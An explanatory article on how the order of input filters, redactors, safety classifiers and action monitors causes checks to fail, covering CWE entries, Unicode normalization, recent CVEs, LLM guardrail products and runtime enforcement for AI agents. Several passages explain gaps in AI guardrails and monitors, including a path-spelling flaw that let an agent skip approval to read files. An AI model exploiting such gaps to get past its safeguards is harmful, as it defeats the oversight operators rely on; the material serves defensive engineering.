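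These entries cover two ways one filter can defeat another. A rewriter can also remove evidence that a later check needs, and a filter can insert characters that the next one misreads.

### Changing text after a check

MITRE's *CWE-179* describes *early validation*, in which a program checks its input before applying another protection that changes it. The program then uses text that it never checked. Suppose a website accepts nicknames of up to 12 characters and then encodes each `&` as `&amp;` so that it displays safely. The nickname `Tom & Jerry` has 11 characters and passes the check, but encoding lengthens it to 15, which exceeds the check's own limit.

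MITRE expected this error to become more common as secure programming spread, because it usually comes from badly implemented defenses. It can occur only in a program with at least two defenses.

MITRE's *CWE-180* covers programs that check an input before converting it to *canonical form*, the single agreed representation of something that can be written in several ways. In a file path, `..` means the folder one level up, so `/safe_dir/../` is another way to write `/`, the top folder. MITRE's example program accepts any path that starts with `/safe_dir/` and only then converts it. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes the check but leads out of the permitted folder. If the program converts the path first, the check receives `/` and rejects it.

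MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. Web addresses can represent a character as a percent sign followed by a code, so `%41` stands for `A` and `%25` stands for the percent sign. Decoding `%2541` gives `%41`, and decoding that gives `A`. A check that runs between the two steps tests `%41`, but the program then uses `A`.

MITRE's *CWE-181* describes programs that check input before filtering it, for instance by deleting unwanted characters. In one example, a script refuses any folder name that contains `..` and then deletes every `~`, because other scripts use that character to identify users' folders. The name `.~.` passes the check, and the deletion turns it into `..`. The hyphen cleaner and the card-number check fail in the same way.

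The remedy listed in this entry is to convert input to canonical form before filtering it. That would not fix the entry's example, because `.~.` is already in canonical form. The script has to delete `~` before it looks for `..`. This order follows from the broader advice in CWE-179 to validate data after both conversion and cleaning. MITRE calls this type of error "probably under-studied".

### Restoring what an earlier filter removed

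MITRE's *CWE-182* describes removals that collapse text into something unsafe. For example, a filter that deletes `bad` from `babadd` in one pass leaves `bad`. Like the stripper that searches for `<b>` only once, this filter has to repeat its search, wherever it is in the stack.

The second of two filters can undo the work of the first, as in the `se<b>cret` example. MITRE lists a real product that removed `..` from file paths and then removed `//`. Given `.//.`, the first step deletes nothing, and the second deletes the slashes and leaves `..`, which the first step was supposed to keep out of the path.

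Swapping the two removals doesn't help, because deleting `..` from `/../` leaves `//`. Two checks that reject any path containing `..` or `//` would be safe in either order. MITRE recommends defining acceptable inputs and rejecting all others or converting them into acceptable ones, instead of relying on a search for bad patterns.

Internet Explorer 8 had a more serious problem of this kind. Its filter against script injection looked for text in a web page that matched suspicious text in the request for that page. When it found a match, it replaced a character in the page to disable the supposed attack. In 2010 Eduardo Vela Nava and David Lindsay showed that the replacement could turn a safe page into an unsafe one.

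Suppose a website cleans a user's comment and puts it inside quotation marks so that the browser will treat it as plain text. An attacker could make the browser's filter change a character in the surrounding code, and the quotation marks would no longer enclose the comment. The browser could then run part of the comment as a script, even though the website's sanitizer had worked correctly.

The website could not fix this by reordering the filters, because the browser always receives the page last. Microsoft changed the filter in security updates and let websites have the browser block a suspicious page instead of rewriting it. The filter then only checks the page, so it can't break an earlier guarantee. The BEK experiments found no sign that the order of Internet Explorer's filters mattered, but they compared those filters only with one another, so they could not have revealed a conflict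 with a website's own sanitizer.

### Removing evidence that a check needs

Suppose a website replaces every email address in a comment with `[EMAIL]` and then checks whether the comment is signed with a banned user's address. The check finds no address, so the website accepts a comment it would have refused if the check had run first.

In this order, the filters can let a banned user's comment appear on the site, though they still keep banned users' addresses out of comments because the redactor removes them. This is a safety gap only if the check was supposed to block the comments themselves. An engineer who wrote down only the requirement about addresses would find nothing wrong in testing.

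None of the four CWE entries describes this error, and the advice to validate after cleaning can cause it. Converting text to canonical form mostly changes how the text is written, so a check can usually run afterwards without losing anything. But a redactor removes information, so a check that needs this information has to run before it. If the redactor's output could also violate the check's guarantee, the check has to run again afterwards.

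### Inserting text that the next filter misreads

Some sanitizers put a backslash before each quotation mark in a user's text so that a database treats the mark as an ordinary character. MITRE lists a database that consumed an extra character whenever it met one it could not convert. If the extra character was the backslash, the database no longer treated the quotation mark as ordinary and could read part of the user's text as a command. Every quotation mark had a backslash before it when the text left the sanitizer, but not necessarily after the conversion.

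A redactor's labels can cause a milder version of this problem. Microsoft's Presidio can turn "Ann owes Bob $40" into "`<PERSON>` owes `<PERSON>` $40". A sanitizer that deletes everything in angle brackets would treat the labels as HTML tags and leave "owes $40". No name leaks, but nothing marks where the names were removed. A filter that rejects HTML would instead block every message in which Presidio found a name.

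An engineer can avoid both results by running the HTML filter first, or by choosing labels that no later filter matches, such as `[PERSON]`. The second option also works when the order can't be changed, but someone has to recheck the labels whenever a new filter is added.

### Why Unicode normalization comes before validation

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows some text to be written in several ways. The letter é can be a single character or an `e` followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on a screen, but a program that compares characters treats them as different.

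*Normalization* converts such variants to one form. Unicode defines four such forms. NFC combines letters with their accents where it can, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace many variants, such as the wide digits used in East Asian text, with ordinary characters.

| Original text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| `e` followed by a separate accent | `é` | `é` |
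| `５１０５` in wide digits | `５１０５` | `5105` |
| `ﬁle`, with `ﬁ` as one character | `ﬁle` | `file` |
| `10²` | `10²` | `102` |

Suppose a check looks for sixteen digits from 0 to 9 in a row, and a customer types a card number in full-width digits. If the check runs before NFKC normalization, it finds no card number, and normalization then converts the digits into one. If normalization runs first, the check finds the number and rejects the message. MITRE links CWE-180 to a secure-coding rule from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that requires this order, "Normalize strings before validating them".

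Normalizing before the check also protects against later components that the engineer doesn't control. Normalization is idempotent, so a mail program that normalizes the text again with the same form doesn't change it, and the check's result still applies. This fails if the mail program uses a form that makes more replacements. For example, NFKC can change text that is already in NFC. Text in NFKC stays the same under both forms.

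A filter between the two steps can also undo the normalization. If an invisible character separates an `e` from its accent, NFC can't combine them. A sanitizer that then deletes the invisible character leaves the `e` directly followed by the accent, so the text is no longer in NFC. Deleting invisible characters before normalizing avoids this.

NFKC can change a number's value, turning `10²` into `102`. To preserve the original, an engineer could normalize a copy for the check and pass on the unmodified text. The check should then run on both versions, because a later component may use either one.

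Length checks also belong after normalization. NFKC turns one Arabic ligature into 18 characters, so a text under the limit can end up far over it. GCVE's *CWE-180*, an index of reported vulnerabilities, describes a related flaw in the chat program stoatchat, which did not check usernames again after sanitizing their Unicode characters. Users could create names that contained forbidden characters or exceeded the intended 32-character limit.

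Normalization doesn't remove every disguise. The Latin letter `a` and the Cyrillic letter `а` look alike, but they remain different characters in all four normalization forms. A word filter can therefore miss a word that mixes the two alphabets, even if the filter runs after normalization.

### Vulnerabilities recorded in 2026

Programmers still make these errors, but how often is unclear. In the fall of 2026, the *CWE-180* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, listed 95 vulnerabilities under this entry. GCVE listed 74, and cve.yack.one's *CWE-180* listed 44.

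The totals come from different dates and depend on which records each index includes. An earlier CIRCL list also contained GitHub's advisories, so it may have counted some flaws twice. The people who file a report choose its label. GCVE lists one NVIDIA record under CWE-180, but the record's description contains only "improper processing of input data", with no explanation of what happened in the wrong order. The counts therefore depend on reporting practice as well as the number of errors, so a rising total would not prove that programmers make more of them.

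One of the most serious cases was in NextAuth.js, a library that lets websites sign users in through an emailed link. According to GitLab's *GHSA-7rqj-j65f-68wh* (2026), the library checked that an address contained only one @ sign before it applied Unicode normalization, so a different character that normalization turns into @ could pass the check. Mail software that normalized the address later could produce an address with two @ signs and send the link to the wrong person, who could then sign in as someone else. OSV's *CVE-2026-73420* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10. The sign-in library and the mail software can come from different developers, so a review of either one alone could miss the problem.

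Loofah, a library that cleans HTML, had a similar flaw inside a single filter. It checked the style instructions in a page, then decoded some of their codes while rebuilding them, and did not check the result. According to CIRCL's record, the decoding could create an instruction to load an address of the attacker's choice. This could reveal a viewer's IP address, although Loofah still removed all scripts. Running the filter twice to test for idempotence would probably have exposed the flaw, because the second run would have checked the decoded instructions.

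The same kind of error has affected AI software. OpenClaw, a coding agent, asks for approval before it reads certain files outside its working folder. CIRCL reports that some versions misclassified alternative spellings of a file's path as locations inside that folder. According to cve.yack.one, an untrusted program connected to the agent could use this error to read such files without approval. Converting the path to canonical form before classifying it would have preserved the approval requirement.

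A check can also fail because the program then uses a different copy of the text from the one it checked. MongoDB's database driver for Node.js checked that a server's name belonged to the expected domain, then built the connection address from the original name. Certain characters in the original could end the name early, so the driver might connect to a different server. According to CIRCL, encryption did not prevent this, because the driver verified the certificate against the wrong server's name.

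The web server Caddy made a lowercase copy of a file path, found where to split the copy, and then split the original at the same position. Converting some characters to lowercase changes their length in bytes, so the position could be wrong, and the server could run the wrong file. GCVE records the flaw as fixed in version 2.11.1. Redactors that run in parallel can also apply a position found in one version of a text to another version.

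The program can prevent such mismatches by passing on the exact text that the check accepted. The advisory for fast-uri, a library that reads web addresses, recommends this to users who can't update immediately. They should check part of the address after normalization, then use that same result instead of the original text, according to cve.yack.one.

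## How do redactors and classifiers around language models interact?

If a redactor runs before a classifier, it may remove words that the classifier needs. If the classifier runs first, it receives the personal data that the redactor is meant to hide, and that data may end up in its logs. A developer who wants both filters has to accept one of these problems or find a way around it. Many developers never make this choice, because the product they use has its own rules about the order.

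### How current products order their filters

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can run several input filters in parallel, which helps when each one has to wait for an external service. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that filters that change the input can give wrong results in this mode, because the outcome may depend on which filter finishes first. NVIDIA recommends running such filters in sequence. The page's example runs a safety classifier and a topic classifier in parallel, and both read the original message because neither changes the text. The page does not specify which version a classifier would read if a redactor ran at the same time.

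That could matter for ordinary messages. The instructions for the safety classifier in this example list "PII/Privacy" (PII is personally identifiable information) among 23 categories of unsafe content. As in the card-number example, the verdict may therefore depend on whether a redactor has already replaced the customer's details.

The gateway Traefik avoids this problem because the filters in its parallel mode only accept or reject. According to Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, every filter receives the same request, and if they all accept it, Traefik forwards the original. The user waits only as long as the slowest filter takes. The first rejection cancels the remaining filters, so if two would reject a message, the user sees the reason from whichever rejects it first.

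Amazon Bedrock also evaluates its policies in parallel, but one type can rewrite text. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says sensitive information filters can replace a name with a tag such as {NAME}, while the other filters can only block or report. AWS does not say whether the others read the original or the masked text. Parallel evaluation suggests that they read the original, but AWS mentions it only for input, so this is less certain for the model's replies.

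A developer can run a small test to find out whether a word filter receives text before or after the redactor masks it. AWS has a "detect" setting, in which a filter reports what it finds but takes no action. The developer could set the redactor to mask names, set a word filter to detect "Okafor", and send a message that contains the name Chidi Okafor. The report would show whether the word filter received the name.

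LangChain runs components in the listed order before a model call and in reverse order after it. Suppose a developer lists a redactor and then a classifier, and both run before and after the call. The classifier receives the redacted version of the user's message. After the call, the classifier runs before the redactor, so it receives the original version of the model's reply.

When a component runs also matters, because LangChain components can run at the start and end of the agent's whole run as well as around each model call. In the example stack in LangChain's guardrails documentation, the keyword filter runs at the start, the redactors run around each model call, and the safety check runs at the end. The keyword filter therefore reads the user's original message, and the safety check reads the redacted reply. If the developer kept the safety check in the same place in the list but rewrote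 it to run after each model call, it would run before the redactors, since it comes later in the list, and would read the original reply.

LangChain advises developers to put critical components first in the list, but the first component is also the last to process a reply. CopilotKit's *Guardrails & DLP*, a guide to a toolkit that works with LangChain, adds that list order is the only way to control when components run. A component has no setting that requires it to run before another one.

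WSO2's gateway applies filters to responses in the reverse of the order it uses for requests. WSO2's *Guardrail execution order* describes one series of filters for the whole organization and another for each model provider. Requests pass through the organization's filters and then the provider's. Responses pass through the provider's filters and then the organization's, and the filters within each series also run in reverse order.

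WSO2 does not state which version of the text each filter receives. If each filter passes its output to the next, a provider-level classifier receives requests after the organization's redactor has changed them, but receives responses before the redactor changes them. For streamed responses, WSO2 says the organization's filters process each piece first, so turning on streaming may change what the classifier receives.

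Several other products redact before most of their checks. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* applies a keyword filter to the original message, masks personal data, and then has language models judge the masked version. TrueFoundry finishes all rewriting before it starts the input checks, so those checks presumably apply to the rewritten message. They run while the model generates its reply, which saves time. OpenAI's guardrails library can mask personal data before the model call and then check for attempts to get around the model's safety rules while the model is running. In replies, it supports only blocking personal data, not masking it.

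The developer has more control in LLM Guard, a library from the security company Protect AI. In Protect AI's sample code, each filter receives the text as the previous filter left it, so the developer's list of filters, including their order, determines what text each one checks.

### When the user reads the reply before the filter does

Many chatbots stream their replies, displaying the first words while the model is still writing the rest. A filter that waits for the complete reply may therefore run after the user has read it. CopilotKit's guide warns that such a filter can clean the stored message after the original has briefly appeared on the screen.

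Traefik holds back the whole reply until every check has finished, so it can't stream. The Polish system described in *PLLuM* can stream one sentence at a time. If a sentence fails a check, the system stops and shows a refusal. When it isn't streaming, it can instead have the model revise the reply and then check the new version. It can't do this while streaming because the user has already received earlier sentences.

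LangChain's redactor holds back the last 128 characters of a reply until more text arrives or the reply ends, so it can find an email address that arrives in two pieces. If a detector looks for something longer than 128 characters, the beginning may reach the user before the redactor recognizes it. The redactor checks replies only if the developer turns on output screening.

### Redacting before or after classification

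PLLuM's developers put redaction before all other filtering. Their system replaces names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details in both prompts and replies with labels such as [PERSON]. The classifiers for harmful, erotic and aggressive content read only the redacted text, so they don't spread personal data to more services and logs. The developers write that this guarantees compliance with European privacy law in all later processing, but that could be true only if the redactor never missed anything.

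A later filter in the same stack blocks text that matches patterns for personal data, which can catch some of the redactor's mistakes.

The complete system runs its redactor before its classifiers. It judged 94% of cases correctly in a test of 1,600 items, 1,000 of which it should have refused. The developers report no comparable test of the reverse order, so the result shows that redacting first can work well, but not whether it works better than redacting after classification.

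The main argument for classifying before redacting is that redaction can make two very different messages identical. For example, "Write a poem mocking Napoleon" and "Write a poem mocking Ann Lee", where Ann Lee is the user's classmate, might both become "Write a poem mocking [PERSON]". No classifier could then tell them apart, although an operator may want to allow one and refuse the other.

Classifying first avoids this, but the classifier has to process everyone's personal data. That may be acceptable if it runs on the operator's own computers. If another company runs the classifier, the operator sends that company the details that the redactor was supposed to protect.

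### How much redaction changes a classifier's results

In *Tau-Eval*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on ordinary English text and tested them on redacted text. An existing classifier faces the same change when a developer puts a redactor in front of it. They compared Microsoft's Presidio with several language models instructed to replace names, dates, locations and professions with invented ones while preserving the meaning.

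The table gives results for Presidio and one of the language models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Scores are percentages. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Original text | After Presidio | After Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (F1) | 83.0 | 80.0 | 41.6 |
| Toxic comments (F1) | 75.6 | 75.7 | 53.2 |
| Fake news (accuracy) | 98.5 | 97.9 | 77.1 |
| Fraudulent emails (accuracy) | 99.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
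| Positive or negative film reviews (accuracy) | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.8 |

After Gemini rewrote the texts, the hate speech classifier did worse than random guessing, which scores 50. Presidio reduced the classifier's performance much less, but in a separate test it masked 66.4% of personal details, compared with 98.4% for Gemini.

Thorough redaction doesn't have to harm classification this much. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, masked 98.7% of personal details, yet the classifier for toxic comments still scored 69.4 on its output. Loiseau and colleagues think the language models did badly on toxic and hateful text because their safety training discourages them from reproducing it, so the redactor may have removed insults as well as names.

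Gemini's low scores do not necessarily indicate a safety gap, because the study scores each verdict against the label of the original text. If the redactor turns a hateful message into a polite one, and the language model receives only the polite one, then the classifier should accept it. The operator still loses information, because a user who regularly sends hateful messages will look harmless in the classifier's records.

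The smaller drop in F1 with Presidio, from 83.0 to 80.0, may be more worrying. Presidio replaces only the details it detects, so a message can stay hateful after Presidio hides the detail the classifier relied on, such as the group the message insults. The paper reports only the combined F1 score, so the drop could also come from more false alarms.

An engineer can't reliably predict how much redaction will harm a classifier's performance by measuring how similar the redacted text is to the original, and has to run the classifier on redacted text to find out. Loiseau and colleagues tested BERTScore, a common similarity measure, as a predictor. For hate speech, its rank correlation with the classifier's performance was 0.007, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

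### Why the effect depends on the task

Redaction seems to matter less when the classifier's decision doesn't depend on who the text is about. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) also trained classifiers on original text and tested them on redacted text. One task was to read a European Court of Human Rights case and predict whether human rights had been violated. The documents contained 86 pieces of personal data on average.

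The best classifier scored 0.86 on the original documents and on documents redacted with labels such as [PERSON], 0.85 on those redacted with random characters, and 0.84 on those redacted with XXXX. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated tests. Accuracy was lower on documents with more personal data even without redaction, probably because those documents are longer and more complex.

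The team's other task was to classify what doctors say to patients, and redaction again had a limited effect in most tests. The redactor did make some odd changes. In one example, it turned "a 54-year-old female" into "a [DATE] female", replacing the patient's age with a misleading label. A classifier that needs the age could not recover it from this text.

A classifier that looks for personal data should react much more strongly to redaction. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) tests a classifier that rates how sensitive a text is. The classifier rated 25.2% of 555 original documents as harmless, and 84.1% after complete masking. If an operator used it to block sensitive documents, running the redactor first would let most of them through in masked form, which could be what the operator wants.

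The same experiment shows that testing redactors one at a time can lead engineers to greatly underestimate their combined effect on the classifier's output. The original documents had an average sensitivity score of 3.25. Masking direct identifiers such as names lowered the score by 0.34, and masking indirect ones such as demographic details lowered it by 0.23. Masking both lowered it by 1.86, more than three times the sum of the separate effects.

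Masking at random raised the score to 3.56, so masks don't always make the classifier rate text as safer. The classifier may associate masks with sensitive text when the real identifiers are still visible, but the experiment doesn't establish why the score rose.

None of these three studies tested a safety classifier from a commercial stack on redacted prompts. Redakto covers medical and legal text, and the sensitivity experiment used documents from an anonymization benchmark. Tau-Eval's results for hate speech and toxic comments are the closest to chatbot safety, but they come from a single type of classifier that the team trained itself. It is therefore unclear how much redaction affects the classifiers companies now use.

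Training the classifier on redacted text might recover some of the lost accuracy, because it would learn to use the words around each label. Tau-Eval's software can do this, but the published results are for classifiers trained on original text. Such training could not help with the two poems, because the messages are identical after redaction.

### When the redactor makes mistakes

The redactor's mistakes also reach the classifier. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared four designs on 100 synthetic resumes containing 900 personal details. The simplest used only regular expressions and the applicant's name, which the system already knew. It caught 88.9% of the details but missed the names of all 100 people listed as references, because a stranger's name doesn't follow a fixed pattern.

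The other three designs added a model that recognizes names, and all three caught every detail. The slowest took about 38 milliseconds per resume and the fastest about 13. A typical language model call took 9,120 milliseconds, so saving time is a poor reason to leave out the name model.

The name model also mistook ordinary words for names. It would have masked part of "pallet jack", a tool for moving goods, if the team had not added a list of exceptions. A similar error could change a safety verdict. Creeping Charlie is a common weed, but a redactor might turn "How do I kill creeping Charlie?" into "How do I kill creeping [PERSON]?" A classifier that might have allowed the original question could then block it.

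The redactors' numbered labels can also cause errors in the next filter. The redactors replace an applicant's full name with [PERSON_1] and the first name on its own with [PERSON_2], so a later filter that counts how often a message mentions each person would treat the applicant as two people.

Yashwant and colleagues recommend falling back on regular expressions if the model that detects names fails to load. This is much better than sending everything unredacted, but the next classifier would then receive names it doesn't normally see. An engineer who had tested only the usual setup would not know how the classifier behaves on that text.

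The perfect scores also come from short resumes with a uniform layout and few different names, and the team expects all four designs to miss some details in real text. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 35 models and 200 varied, hand-labeled documents, about half of them based on real ones. It distinguishes details that a redactor must always mask, such as passwords, from details whose sensitivity depends on context.

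Their measure, R-Score, divides the amount of mandatory information the redactor masks by the number of mandatory items plus penalties. The penalties are for masking harmless text and for masking only part of a context-dependent item. A redactor that fully masks eight of ten mandatory items and also masks two harmless words, at one penalty point each, scores 8/(10 + 2), or about 0.67.

Leading language models with access to tools scored highest, averaging 0.71. The best small model based on BERT, an older type of language model, scored 0.58, as did a dedicated privacy filter from OpenAI. GLiNER, a family of small models that find names and other items in text, reached 0.47. A classifier that runs after any of these redactors will therefore often receive text that lacks details it could have used or still contains details it should not have received.

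Better models may not fully solve this, because people disagree about what to mask. In a study, 85 participants agreed with the benchmark on 89.4% of mandatory redactions and 94.1% of safe text, but on only 47.7% of context-dependent details. The operator has to decide what the classifier should receive in those cases.

Redactors can also mislabel the details they mask. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) tested three redaction models, including Presidio, and found that in 67% of test cases they gave the wrong type to details they had detected. A wrong label, such as [PHONE_NUMBER], hardly matters to someone who only wants to hide an account number. But a classifier that looks for requests to move money might need a label showing that the message contained an account number. Redakto's good results with descriptive labels may not carry over to a redactor whose labels are often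 wrong.

### Putting the real values back

Some stacks hide personal data from the language model but still need it in the reply. In LLM Guard, one filter replaces "John Doe" with `[REDACTED_PERSON_1]` and stores the name in a "vault". Protect AI's *Deanonymize Scanner* describes another filter that finds this label in the model's reply and puts the name back. A customer can then receive a letter that begins "Dear John Doe", although the model never received the name.

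Restoring the values changes the text, so it can undo the guarantee of an earlier output check. Suppose a check requires replies to be valid JSON, a format in which programs exchange data. The reply might be:

`{"company": "[ORG_1]"}`

This passes. If the company is Toys "R" Us, restoring its name gives:

`{"company": "Toys "R" Us"}`

The quotation marks around the R now end the value too early, so a program can't read the reply. The check worked correctly, but it ran on an earlier version of the text, and the stack delivered the final version unchecked.

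A safety classifier might also accept "[PERSON_1] was fired for stealing" as part of an invented story, but once the name is restored, the user receives an accusation against a real person. The classifier's guarantee covers the text the user receives only if restoring the redacted values preserves it.

LangChain's reversed order makes this situation likely. A redactor at the front of the list processes the request first and, if it also restores the values after the model call, processes the reply last. This protects privacy because no other filter in that list receives the real values, but it also means that none of them checks the final reply.

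Restoring the values before the output check would fix this, but it would also give the check personal data. Some checks have to run before the values are restored. For example, a check that blocks personal data in replies would reject "Dear John Doe" if it ran afterward, even though the operator wants the customer to receive that greeting. The operator could run that check first, restore the values, and then run the format check and the safety classifier on the complete reply.

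Restoring the original values can also fail without breaking any guarantee. Protect AI's filter restores them by text replacement, so the model must copy each label exactly. If the model writes "Dear Person 1" instead, the filter finds nothing to replace and the customer receives a letter with that greeting. A redactor that runs on the reply before the filter restores the values could cause the same problem by changing the labels.

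### Models that do both jobs at once

Another approach is to have one model both classify the message and find the personal data in it. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a family of small models that do both in a single pass. The two smaller versions need about 0.02 seconds per message on a data-center processor.

Redaction and classification both use the original text, so neither has to come first, and redaction can't remove evidence the classifier needs. The system also doesn't need two separate models. Some redaction tools find every match before changing any text so they can resolve overlaps, and this approach extends that idea to safety classification.

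A joint model solves only part of the problem, because its verdict applies to the original message while the language model receives the redacted one. If masking changes the meaning, as with "creeping [PERSON]", the verdict may not fit the redacted text. In this respect, using a joint model is equivalent to running the classifier first. The joint model still processes personal data, though it is small enough for many operators to run on their own hardware.

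The small size reduces accuracy. The largest version averaged 76.9 on five safety tests, while the best of the much larger classifiers averaged 86.4. The gap was widest for judging replies and for messages in several languages.

Other steps still run after the model. In the team's own system, the model mainly finds names and addresses, and fixed rules find phone numbers, card numbers and other structured data. The system then merges neighboring pieces. Addresses need this step because the models usually mark the street and city separately, while the test counts only the complete address as correct. Address scores were near zero before merging, but one of the smaller versions reached 68.7 afterwards.

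The same processing can make results worse for names. GLiNER2, the model the team built on, was the best at finding names by itself, but its score fell from 85.2 to 60.6 after the later steps. One of the team's smaller models scored 75.7 after those steps. An engineer who chose a model by its standalone score would therefore have picked the wrong one for this system.

Minko and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a stronger classifier to make up for the lower safety scores. The operator must then decide whether that classifier receives the original message or the redacted one.

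## What happens when several controls rewrite an agent's actions?

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, and two controls can change each payment before it goes out. One caps payments at 100, and the other adds a 10% fee. The agent proposes a payment of 120. If the cap runs first, it lowers the payment to 100, and the fee then raises it to 110, which is over the cap. If the fee runs first, it raises the payment to 132, and the cap then lowers it to 100.

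This can happen even if the agent respects the cap. A payment of 95 passes the cap unchanged, and the fee then raises it to 104.50. The two orders give the same result only for payments up to about 90.91, which stay within the cap after the fee.

The cap has to run last because a fee added after it can push the total over the limit. But if the company still keeps the 12 that the fee control added, the supplier receives only 88 of the 100. A single control that applied both rules together could set the supplier's share at 90.90 and the fee at 9.09, for a total of 99.99.

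### Monitors that edit actions

Security researchers studied such controls long before AI agents existed, under the name *runtime enforcement*. A monitor receives each action that a program attempts and decides what happens. In the earliest formal analysis, a monitor could only stop the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyzed monitors that can also suppress an action or insert new ones. An *edit automaton* can do both, so it could enforce the payment cap by suppressing a payment of 120 and inserting one of 100.

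A good monitor must be both sound and transparent. *Soundness* means that the actions it lets through always obey the policy. *Transparency* means that if the program's actions already obey the policy, the monitor does not change their meaning. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that suppresses every action never lets a violation through.

The paper's main example is a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. If a customer takes apples before paying, the monitor holds back that action. If she then pays immediately, the monitor releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. A monitor that can only suppress actions could not do this, because letting her take the apples might allow a theft, while suppressing the action might ruin an honest purchase, since the monitor could not restore the action later.

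Ligatti and colleagues prove that for any policy a program can check on a single sequence of actions, there is an edit automaton that enforces it. The automaton holds back actions until the sequence so far obeys the policy, then releases them.

This result is less useful for AI agents than it sounds, because an agent often needs the output of one action to choose the next. If the monitor holds back a database query, the agent has nothing to continue with. The paper also considers monitors that must pass on each valid action immediately. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies whose violations no later action can repair. A payment cap is a safety property, but the apple policy isn't, because paying afterwards repairs the violation. Under these conditions, a monitor that can suppress and insert actions can't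 enforce any more policies than one that can only stop the program.

### Two monitors in series

As with filters, two sound monitors in series enforce both policies if the second keeps the first one's policy satisfied. A transparent second monitor can break the first policy only when it has to intervene, because otherwise it leaves the meaning of the actions unchanged.

Two monitors that can only stop the program always work together if they enforce safety properties, because cutting off the end of a sequence that obeys such a property can't create a violation. In either order, the program stops just before the first action that would violate either property.

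Suppression is riskier. Suppose the apple market adds a monitor that suppresses payments for more than 10 apples, and a customer takes 20 apples and pays for them. If the market monitor runs first, it releases both actions. The new monitor then suppresses the payment, and the customer gets 20 apples for free. If the new monitor runs first, the payment never reaches the market monitor, so the market monitor doesn't release the apples.

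Sometimes two monitors conflict whichever runs first. Suppose one monitor inserts a log entry after every email, and another inserts an email to an administrator after every log entry. The agent sends one email. If the logging monitor runs first, the sequence ends with an unlogged email to the administrator. If it runs second, the sequence ends with a log entry that no email follows. No finite sequence that contains an email can satisfy both policies, so the email has to be blocked.

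Later research found that combining monitors, whether in series or in parallel, does not always enforce policies that a finite-state machine can check, although it works for some narrower classes of these policies. A further study found a parallel method that works for all policies that such a machine can check.

Another approach is to combine the policies before deciding on an action. *A Calculus for Composing Security Policies* (2002) presents a programming language for this, with operators for "and" and "or". Carter (2012), in *A Principled Approach to Policy Composition for Runtime Enforcement Mechanisms*, describes operators that can grant an action, deny it or replace it with another. These operators keep no state, so an engineer can define them with truth tables. For a payment of 120, the cap would produce 100 and the fee would produce 132, and the table would have to specify what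 happens when the two results differ. The engineer still has to choose, but others can review the choice in the table.

### Approving one purchase and making another

Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, studies an agent that restocks a retailer. Three controls, called gates, evaluate each purchase:

- The authority gate limits how much a purchase may be worth.
- The resource gate keeps its cost and carbon emissions within a budget.
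- The evidence gate checks the data behind it, and can replace a faulty unit cost with a trusted value from its own store.

Each gate's response depends on the purchase, its context, the evidence and the gate's own state, such as the remaining budget. The possible responses, from most to least permissive, are admit, substitute, degrade, escalate and block. The last two hold the purchase. If the gates' responses differ, the strictest one applies. As with checks on text, the order of the gates can't affect the outcome if none of them changes the purchase.

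Adding up scores would be less safe than taking the strictest response. If each gate gives 0 or 1 and a purchase needs a total of 2, the purchase can go through with two gates' approval even if a third blocks it. A threshold of 2.5 would prevent this.

When the evidence gate corrects a unit cost, the authority gate may have checked the purchase using the uncorrected cost. In one case from the experiment, a faulty record valued a purchase at 31.06, below the authority gate's limit of 35.54, but the corrected value was 40.02. A *single-pass* system sends the original purchase to every gate once, so the authority gate approves it at 31.06. The system then applies the correction, and the agent makes a purchase worth 40.02. The reverse can also happen. If the faulty cost is too high, the system can hold a purchase that would comply after correction.

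Besanson's solution makes the corrections first, recomputes every value that depends on them, and then sends the corrected purchase through all the gates again. In the first test run of 10,164 decisions, this stopped 239 purchases that violated the limit but that the single-pass system let through. Over 30 runs, the two methods disagreed on whether to allow a purchase an average of 207.5 times per run. An audit found no violations with the new method in any run. Besanson deliberately set each limit between the faulty and corrected values, so the tests show that the error can happen but don't measure how common it is.

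The proof that the method works assumes that the gates are deterministic, that corrections are idempotent and limited in number, and that the evidence gate accepts the corrected value. It also assumes that nothing relevant changes between the final evaluation and the purchase. That assumption could fail if two agents share a budget of 60, because both might receive approval to spend it before either does.

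### Two corrections that do not commute

In a second workflow, the resource gate can also change the purchase by reducing the quantity to the largest amount that fits the cost and carbon budgets. Suppose the agent wants 10 units and the cost budget is 60. A faulty record lists the unit cost as 5, but the correct cost is 10.

| Order | After the first correction | Final purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the cost, then fit the budget | 10 units, worth 100 | 5 units, worth 50 |
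| Fit the budget, then correct the cost | 10 units, worth 50 | 10 units, worth 100 |

Six units would cost exactly 60, but the purchase must also fit the carbon budget. When the controls run in the second order, the resource gate does not reduce the quantity because the purchase appears to cost only 50. Correcting the cost then puts the purchase over budget.

Besanson compared the two orders on a grid of 243 combinations of quantities, costs and budgets, and the results differed for 86. They also differed for 150 of 200 random combinations outside the grid. The system therefore always corrects the cost first. Running the final purchase through all the gates again would also catch the error in the second order, but it would hold the whole purchase when the agent could have bought five units.

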